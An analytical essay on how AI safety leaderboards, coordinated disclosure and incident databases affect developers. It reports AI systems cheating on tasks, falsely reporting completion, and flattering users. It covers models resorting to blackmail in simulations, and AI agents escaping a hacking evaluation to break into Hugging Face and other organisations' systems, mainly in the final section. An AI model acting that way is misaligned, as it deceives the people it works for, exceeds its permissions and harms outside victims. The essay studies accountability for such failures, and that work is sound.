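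More recent accusations also concern competition in general. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI, said that nobody yet knows how to control AI safely and that people may not find out in time "if we keep racing" (NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026)). California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

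Of these cases, only Meta's variants and the 2024 contest for first place clearly involve a leaderboard, and neither case measures safety effort. The companies would compete for customers and investors even without Arena. A capability ranking probably adds most to this competitive pressure when it rewards something that conflicts with safety, such as flattery. A publisher could reduce the harm by testing for that conflict and showing the result next to the rank.

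### Balancing refusals against helpfulness

Safety leaderboards try to direct the same competitive instinct towards safety. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) observed that results were fairly standardised for the best-known capability tests but largely not for safety tests. Four publishers launched safety leaderboards between July and December 2026. One was Arena itself, whose Alignment Index measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or falsely report that they have finished a task. The index uses sessions with real users, so developers can't learn the questions in advance.

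The Artificial Analysis Safety Index gives refusing harmful requests more weight than answering harmless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose refusals count twice as much.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 85% | 95% | 88.3 |
| Cautious | 98% | 60% | 85.3 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |
| Careless | 60% | 75% | 65.0 |

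The balanced model ranks above the cautious one, as most customers would want. But the useless model that refuses everything still ranks above the careless one. A publisher can avoid this by ranking only models that meet a minimum compliance rate. Artificial Analysis also publishes refusal rates, so readers can see whether a high score comes from caution or good judgment.

Tests for excessive caution can become less useful as models improve. XSTest has 450 requests, some of them harmless but dangerous-sounding and others unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists the test as saturated, which means models now score too well for it to distinguish between them. A leaderboard that kept such a test in its average would reward developers for a problem they had already solved.

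The Artificial Analysis index leaves out much of what has gone wrong in practice. Artificial Analysis lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, and malicious use of an AI agent's software tools among the risks for future editions. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users could therefore have done well on the index if it refused the right requests. The index's narrow choice of harms makes its scoring hard to dispute but gives developers no reason to work on the harms it omits.

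### Grading against a reference system

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades chatbots instead of ranking them. Its AILuminate benchmark rates each one on a five-grade scale from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing it with a reference system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the reference system represents accessible models, meaning open-weight ones with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

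A chatbot earns a Poor if it gives more than three times as many unsafe answers as the reference, a Fair if it gives between one and a half and three times as many, and a Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many. Very Good requires fewer than half as many. Excellent requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand, regardless of the reference's score.

Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the test requests. A chatbot with a rate of 2.5% would get a Good. If small models improved and MLCommons updated the reference to one with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot would drop to a Fair. Most grades therefore become harder to earn as small models get safer, which keeps some pressure on developers without forcing them to compete for first place.

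A small free model is a weak reference because a rich developer may find it easy to beat, and a more capable model can do more damage with each unsafe answer. MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. The benchmark also uses single artificial requests, so it can't detect safeguards that fail in a long conversation.

### Testing agents

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of these gaps, because it also tests how AI agents behave while they work for a user. It had reports on 78 models in early December 2026. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them, and keep the questions private. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to get past models' safeguards, and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes.

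Its test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, runs agents through 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Two other tests measure how well safeguards hold when someone asks for help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives results for three models from November 2026, and lower scores are better in every column.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheated on tasks |
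|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The safeguard figures give the chance that the safeguards fail in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against a model with a 1.4% failure rate, and about 95% of the time against one with a 5.7% rate. The model with the lower rate is still harder to misuse, but a low percentage is less reassuring than it looks unless the developer also notices and blocks people who keep trying.

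Comparisons between developers can hide differences between their models. In its press release, Gray Swan (2026) wrote that five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest cheating rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Its website gives Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%, lower than the highest of those five rates. News coverage repeated the simpler claim. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, credits OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Google gets little public credit for its better model if readers remember only company names.

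*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported that safeguards against misuse varied more than a hundredfold between leading developers' models.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and says it keeps full control over what it publishes. But it also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. Even so, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November competition, where 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded.

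The 12 benchmarks cover the same five areas as the list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed with Artificial Analysis, and Gray Swan supported that project too. The two December leaderboards use different tests, but the same group of companies influenced which risks both cover. Good safety results on both are therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than good results from two fully independent publishers would be.

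### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable in general. Ren and colleagues (2024) used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?*, they gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on ordinary capability tests. They then calculated how closely the results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

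Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with models' general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A model that knows more will usually do better on it, even if its developer has done nothing to make the model more honest. Scores on other benchmarks, including some on sycophancy, had little connection with capability.

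A benchmark whose scores closely track capability is a poor choice for a publisher who wants more safety effort. The developers with the most capable models would rank highest automatically, and every developer's score would rise with each new generation of models. Customers might still find the benchmark useful, because a right answer is still right if it comes from better knowledge. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since scores assigned by coin toss would also be unrelated to capability.

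Ren and other colleagues later built MASK (2025), a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. A model first answers a neutral question, which shows what it believes, and is then pressured to say something else. It counts as lying only if it contradicts that belief. Larger models were more knowledgeable but not more honest, so a developer would have to work on honesty specifically to raise its score.

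Artificial Analysis has made this check easier by plotting its safety scores against its measure of intelligence. If the points lay close to a rising line, the safety ranking would add little to the capability ranking. Models far above or below the line would be more interesting, because their developers have done better or worse on safety than capability predicts.

### Changes to models after a poor safety result

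The best evidence that safety leaderboards improve safety would be a developer that ranked badly, fixed its model in response, and then did better on questions the developer had never seen. A clear case is hard to find. The two December leaderboards are only days old, so developers have had no time to train new models since they came out.

Google's results show how easily someone could credit a ranking with an improvement it didn't cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Arena listed on September 2, cheated in 62.8% of runs on Gray Swan's test, according to iAfrica. Gray Swan's November reports give rates of 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The public ranking can't have prompted this drop, because Gray Swan announced its tracker on December 1, after all three models were finished. Google may have found the problem itself or heard about it privately. The three are also different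 kinds of model, so the lower rates may not reflect any work on cheating.

NVIDIA's Nemotron comes closer. On December 2, days after the model came last in the November competition, Gray Swan added test results for a version labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's name for models it has made more resistant to attack, so this appears to be a hardened Nemotron. But Gray Swan seems to have done the hardening itself, and the work may have begun before the competition. A publisher that sells fixes for the faults it finds also has a commercial interest in finding them, which is one more reason for it to let outsiders check its results.

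By contrast, OpenAI began withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users three days after releasing it. Customers were complaining about this specific fault and posting examples publicly.

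## Naming companies for a specific fault

The customers who complained about the flattering version of GPT-4o told OpenAI exactly what was wrong. A low place in a ranking would have told it much less. Security researchers have a procedure for reporting specific faults, called coordinated disclosure, and researchers who study AI products have adapted it:

1. Document the fault so that the company can reproduce it.
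2. Warn the company privately.
3. Set a date for publication.
4. Publish on that date with the company's name, and include its reply or its fix.
5. Test the product again.

A private warning gives the company time to fix the fault before outsiders can exploit it, and a set date for publication gives it a reason not to put off the work.

### The Gender Shades audit

Gender Shades is the best-known use of this procedure on AI products. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Other test sets of the time had far fewer women and dark-skinned people, so a high error rate for those groups could go unnoticed.

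All three products classified gender as either male or female, which made mistakes easy to count, as MIT News pointed out. They misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

On December 19, 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper with the company names removed, so that none would learn how the others had done. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on February 9, 2018.

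*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table shows how often each product was wrong about darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in February 2018 | Error in May 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
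| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The three named companies had all released new versions, and their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM's release came only two weeks after the New York Times article, so the company had almost certainly started work before the public naming. It may have been reacting to the private warning and the approaching publication, or an update may already have been under way.

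IBM's figures show why an outsider should do the retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found, but it had counted only the photographs on which its software was at least 99% confident.

### Whether naming caused the improvement

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the audit had improved the products it targeted much more than the others. But they could not compare changes in the two groups, as the mine safety study did, because nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Both companies may have improved just as much from a worse start. Both were also already doing better in August 2018 than IBM and Megvii had done before anyone named them.

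This objection is limited because Amazon and Kairos probably improved less than IBM, which improved the least of the named companies, by 17.7 points. If Amazon had improved by the same amount, its error rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 49% in 2017, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Kairos's would have been 40%, higher than any named company's.

The difference could still have other causes. The comparison group had only two companies, and the researchers did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police forces used its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study. Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had fewer people to work on the problem. On the other hand, both companies could read the news about their competitors. If that led them to improve, the comparison understates the effect of the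 publicity.

### Amazon's response and later tests

When the follow-up came out in January 2019, Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, called it misleading in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. AWS argued that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces, which is what police use the software for. It also said the researchers had tested a version that predated significant improvements made in November 2018. Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 photographs had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

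Amazon was right that the two tasks differ, but the US standards agency NIST later studied 189 algorithms and found a similar problem in face matching. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The complaint about the outdated version is a reason to retest, but it doesn't make the August result wrong. The newer version also means that Amazon improved its product before Raji and Buolamwini named it. The company was already under pressure from a critical test of its face matching that the American Civil Liberties Union published in 2018.

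Later tests by outsiders support Amazon's claim to have improved at guessing gender. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies' products in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest accuracy across four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

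| Company | Earlier public audit of gender guesses | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap on the task that researchers had publicly audited, but had a gap of about 29 points on age, which nobody had audited. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only what the auditors test. But age is also harder to guess. Amazon's software was within eight years of the correct age only 58% of the time, so some of that gap may have been hard to fix quickly.

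The improvement on gender may also look larger than it was. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, ran the original photographs through Amazon's software again, and it was wrong about only 3.3% of the darker-skinned women. They warned that companies might by then have trained their products on those photographs. On a separate collection of police-style mugshots, the software was wrong about 7.1% of African American women and 0.5% of white men. The 7.1% is far better than the earlier 31.4%, though the two figures come from different photographs. The software was still about 14 times as likely to be wrong about a black woman as about a white man.

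A fix can also cause harm that the retest doesn't measure. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), IBM drew on its contact with Buolamwini in creating a new, more varied database of a million faces. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to this use.

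In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its face recognition software. IBM left the market, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. These announcements came during widespread protests for racial equality, so Gender Shades was at most one cause among several. Computer Weekly reported that Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, but that a US government inventory showed in January 2024 that the FBI was using the software. Promises about who may use a product are harder for outsiders to check than error rates, which they can retest at any time.

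### Press releases about workplace safety

Gender Shades covered three companies. A study of American workplaces covers many more and has a proper comparison group. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Each release named the employer and described the violations, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications.

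Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure the effect of publicity. A site fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the larger fine. If sites near the one fined $41,000 then become safer than sites near the one fined $39,000, the press release is the likely reason.

The method would fail if employers or inspectors adjusted fines to stay below the cutoff. OSHA had not told the public where the cutoff was, and in a draft of the paper, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), Johnson found no suspicious cluster of fines on either side of it.

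OSHA did not always follow its own rule, so Johnson had to adjust for that. He looked at later inspections of sites in the same industry within 5 kilometres. When the first site's fine was above the cutoff, the chance of a press release was 24 percentage points higher, and inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at the nearby sites. If the press releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was:

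0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The usual number of violations was 2.3, so this is a reduction of 73%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error in Johnson's *Online Appendix* that ranges from a reduction of about 19% to no violations at all. Within 50 kilometres the reduction was about 30%, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 52%. Nearby sites also had fewer injuries, which makes it less likely that they had merely become better at hiding violations.

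Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and each found about 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same site by 48%. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194, close to Johnson's result. His 2017 draft gave a figure of 40 or more, so 210 is a rough estimate at best.

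The evidence for an effect on the publicised sites is weaker. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. A publisher that judges its work only by what the named company does next may therefore miss most of the benefit.

Nearby employers' violations of the rules in the press release fell by about the same number as their violations of other rules. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, closed the gap on gender but still had a large one on age. An employer can't predict which violations an inspector will find, but a face-analysis company could guess that researchers would repeat a published test. An auditor of AI products could create similar uncertainty by retesting the published fault along with one or two unannounced related tasks.

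Johnson also found that employers improved after a press release where unions were strong, but he found no improvement where they were weak. He thinks publicity helped workers demand safer conditions. Staff at AI developers seldom have a union, but experienced researchers are hard to replace, so they may have similar power if they choose to use it.

Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. Comparing employers on either side of the cutoff largely answers this, because the other influences should be much the same for both groups. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but Johnson still found fewer violations in the third year. Foulke's best objection is that an employer with a hundred minor violations might never get a press release, while an employer with a single serious one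 would. A list of AI faults that includes only spectacular failures would have the same weakness.

The policy lapsed when the officials who supported it left. Feldman (2017) reported in *Cone of Silence on enforcement news from U.S. Labor Department* that OSHA had issued no enforcement releases in the first six weeks of the Trump administration. By the summer of 2026, OSHA was again announcing large fines and naming the employers, according to its *News Releases*.

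### How long to wait before publishing

Unlike an article about biased software, published details of a security flaw make the software more dangerous, because attackers can use them until the vendor, the company that makes the software, releases a fix and users install it. But a vendor has less reason to hurry if it knows the researcher will stay silent. Giving the vendor a deadline before publishing the details is a compromise between these two risks.

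Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. Since 2025 it has also named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving details that would help an attacker. Customers can then question the vendor while it is still working on the fix.

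Publicity seems to make software vendors release fixes faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

A simple comparison of their data appears to show the opposite, because vendors took longer to fix flaws that researchers disclosed publicly. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis, offers the likely explanation that researchers tended to report the most serious flaws privately and that vendors fix serious flaws first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger estimated that fixes took 35% longer when only the vendor knew. This estimate deserves little weight because the statistical model fits the data poorly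 and, in a model of that type, the positive coefficient for private disclosure would normally mean that fixes came sooner.

Naming several companies at once may add to the pressure. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several vendors shared. How long a vendor took to release a fix depended on the other companies with the same flaw, both competitors and those in other markets. Many AI models share weaknesses too, so an auditor who finds a way around one model's safeguards should try it on the others before sending any warnings.

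A deadline is useful only if the company can meet it. Buolamwini and Gebru published after 52 days, before any of the three companies had released a new version. IBM would have met a 90-day deadline, but Microsoft and Megvii would have missed it by more than three months. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after three days because it could restore the previous one. An auditor could ask for a temporary measure, such as a filter, within days and allow several months for retraining.

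AI has made software flaws much easier to find than to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covers the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public record of flaws its AI found. The record marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a confirmed fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the record did not yet mark as fixed.

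Suppose a small team can fix five flaws a week and receives 200 reports on the same day, each due to be published after 90 days. The team will have fixed about 64 flaws by then, and the other 136 will become public without a fix. This would put users at risk, and readers could not tell from the unfixed flaws how hard the team had worked. Automated tests can find similar numbers of failures in AI safeguards. An auditor that finds hundreds should group those with the same cause and report the most dangerous first.

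### A missing document

Outsiders can find some faults without testing a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for important new models. TechCrunch reported the missing card on April 3. Google replied that the model was still experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

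Google published a model card on April 16, about two months before general availability, which is some evidence that the criticism made it act sooner. But the card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained little about safety tests. Google published a much fuller technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the model card on the same day.

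The criticism may have changed Google's habits, but that summer the company had also signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires documentation. Either way, the change was in disclosure. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so the late model card is not evidence of more safety work.

The same kind of criticism had less effect on OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. The company said the model was not at the frontier, so it did not need one. Google and OpenAI could both argue whether the promise applied to a particular model. A publisher can prevent this by stating beforehand which releases need a report, when it is due and which test results it must contain.

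### Faults that suit this procedure

Naming companies worked best when the fault was narrow. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii each had one error rate to reduce for one group of people, and could hardly claim to have reduced it if they hadn't. But the narrow focus also let Microsoft and Amazon leave their errors on age uncorrected.

The companies also knew roughly what to do. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the need for more varied training data, and the fix improved their products overall, cutting total error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. A company has less to gain from a fix that delays a release or makes a model refuse more requests. The American employers paid for safer workplaces after a press release only where workers could insist on them.

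The retest provided evidence of which companies had fixed their products. The companies also stood to gain from these fixes, because the retest reported their improvement as publicly as the first study had reported their errors.

Corvane, the invented developer whose safeguards fail in long conversations, would be a good company to name. An auditor could write to Corvane that its model refused 200 harmful requests at the start of a conversation but answered 120 of them after 40 harmless messages. The auditor would promise to retest the model in 90 days, using new requests and conversations of different lengths, and to publish both results. Corvane's engineers could start on a fix immediately. The criticism that Corvane has no adequate plan for controlling AI far more capable than people might matter more, but nobody yet knows what fix would be sufficient or how to test for one.

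## Compiling incident lists without rewarding silence

An auditor can test any product on the market, but some of the most serious failures happen inside a company, where outsiders can't see them. An incident list includes these failures only if somebody reports them. A developer that looks for its own failures and admits them will therefore have a longer list than one that does neither, and a reader who counts entries may prefer the more dangerous company.

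### What a count of incidents measures

The AI Incident Database, whose numbering had passed 1,800 incidents by late 2026, and the OECD's monitor both depend on information that is already public. The OECD's software groups news articles about the same event and labels the event an incident if harm has occurred, or a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. The monitor counted more incidents in January 2026 than the database did in all of 2025, mostly because the monitor collects entries with software and the database relies on human editors.

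Some entries involve no harm. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), which the monitor logged in April 2026, covers Anthropic's finding that one of its models sometimes resorted to blackmail and cheating in high-pressure simulations. The entry states that nobody was harmed in the real world. A developer that never ran these simulations would have no such entry.

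The number of entries for a developer is roughly the product of four things:

entries = amount of use × incidents per use × share noticed × share made public

Only the number of incidents per use measures how safe the product is. The share of incidents made public depends on how candid the developer is and on the press, which writes more about famous companies.

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a competitor called Norvik. Both sell AI agents that carry out tasks for customers.

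| | Norvik | Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 400 million | 100 million |
| Harmful incidents per 10 million tasks | 1 | 6 |
| Harmful incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Incidents that anyone notices | 30 (75%) | 12 (20%) |
| Incidents that become public | 24 (80% of those) | 3 (25% of those) |

Norvik's agents are six times as safe per task as Corvane's, but its list is eight times as long. Adjusting for the amount of use narrows the gap, but Norvik would still look twice as dangerous, with 0.6 entries per 10 million tasks to Corvane's 0.3. If Corvane began to monitor its agents properly, noticed 80% of the incidents and published 80% of those, its list would grow from 3 entries to 38 without its agents becoming any worse.

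In June 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published its first count of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Tesla had a great many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers might hear of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that the figures were unsuitable for comparing companies, but journalists still made the comparison in many headlines.

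### When silence should count as bad news

In theory, a company shouldn't gain by hiding bad results, because outsiders will assume the worst. The economists Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), both reached this conclusion.

Suppose five developers have each run the same safety test, and their scores are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Everyone knows that all five ran the test and what the scores were, but customers don't know which developer got which score. Nobody can publish a false result. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each scored the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 can do better by publishing, so they do. The three still silent average 40, so the one with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the one with 40 publishes, and customers can work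 out that the remaining developer scored 20.

In practice, people are not suspicious enough of withheld information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which one player could reveal or hide a number and another had to guess it. Guessers overestimated the hidden numbers, which benefited players who hid low ones.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) describes a deeper problem, which is that outsiders often don't know whether a company has any information to disclose. Suppose only five of ten developers have run the test, with the same five scores as before. The other five have nothing to publish and can't prove it. Customers expect those five to be average, at 60.

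If the developers that scored 20 and 40 also stay silent, the silent group has seven members, and their average is (5 × 60 + 20 + 40) / 7, or about 51. The developer that scored 60 still gains by publishing, but the one that scored 40 does better by staying silent, because customers can't tell it apart from the developers that ran no test. For the same reason, the developer that scored 20 gains about 31 points.

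A developer that says "We know of no incidents" may have had none, or may not have looked for any. A publisher that finds out which developers have looked can keep the others from passing as incident-free, even if it learns nothing about what was found.

In Dye's model, looking for problems does a company no harm, because it can hide a bad result. But if a court or regulator can later force it to hand over the result, a company that suspects bad news may decide not to look, and outsiders find that kind of concealment hardest to prove.

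### What companies, hospitals and pilots report

Companies seem to hide their worst news. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared cyberattacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one was discovered.

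The researchers think that companies had withheld the more severe attacks, though investors might instead have been punishing the cover-up. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Their data can't include attacks that nobody outside the company discovered, so the true extent of hiding is unknown. These findings imply that voluntary reports to an incident list will lean towards mild cases and cases that were about to become public anyway.

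A long incident list can be a good sign, as it is in hospitals. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) covers reports of patient safety incidents from all acute hospitals in England. Hospitals that reported more incidents also scored better on safety culture in a staff survey and had better ratings for managing risk. Falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff were also reporting problems easier to overlook or conceal.

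These are correlations, and the researchers found no link between reporting rates and death rates, so hospitals with more reports were not clearly safer for patients. But a ranking that put the hospitals with the fewest reported incidents first would have placed those with the weaker safety culture at the top.

Aviation has done the most to make reports safe to file. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the year after the crash. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting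 the reports.

NASA removes the names of people and airlines before it adds a report to its public database. Pilots who report a violation also get limited immunity. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

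NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year on these terms. They help identify problems such as a confusing instruction or a badly marked runway, but nobody can use them to compare airlines, and NASA warns that they don't show how common a problem is. The scheme gives up public pressure on named companies to get information it would not otherwise receive.

### Self-driving cars

California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how far the cars had driven and how often a test driver had taken over or the software had disengaged because of a fault. The state published the figures by company, and journalists ranked the companies by the ratio of the two.

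The Chinese company Baidu ranked first for 2019, with about 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Google's sister company Waymo with about 13,219. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles with six disengagements, while Waymo had driven about 1.45 million miles with 110. Three more disengagements would have put Baidu behind Waymo.

Companies also chose where to drive and had to judge which disengagements met the state's definition. A company could improve its score by testing on quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, then a senior executive at General Motors' self-driving company Cruise, publicly dismissed the idea that disengagements show whether a car is ready for customers. He was right about the measure, although Cruise later badly mishandled a more serious kind of report.

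On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists about the first impact but not the dragging. Its staff played a video of the crash in meetings with regulators but did not mention the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging in the video.

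California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came in 2024:

- $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which also oversees robotaxi services
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

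Cruise's penalties totalled about $2.1 million, at a time when it was losing billions of dollars a year. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, Vogt resigned as chief executive, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The crash and the company's existing problems contributed to this, so nobody can say how much of the damage the omission caused. Still, a regulator that can withdraw a licence has more power over a company than one that can only issue fines of this size.

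### The disclosures of 2026

AI developers faced a similar decision in July 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models, which had reached the internet during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on August 26. A security alert on July 19 led the company to the agents' activity, and it connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day. But some people at OpenAI had part of the information weeks before those who could have acted on it. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know that the agents had been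 communicating with one another.

OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection. It had less freedom to stay silent than most companies that discover a failure, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. This fits the finding that companies disclose cyberattacks when outsiders are already suspicious.

Anthropic's case was different because nobody outside the company suspected anything. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

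Until July 23, Anthropic could truthfully have said it knew of no such incident. Journalists and volunteer editors could not have listed these cases either, because even the victims did not know about them.

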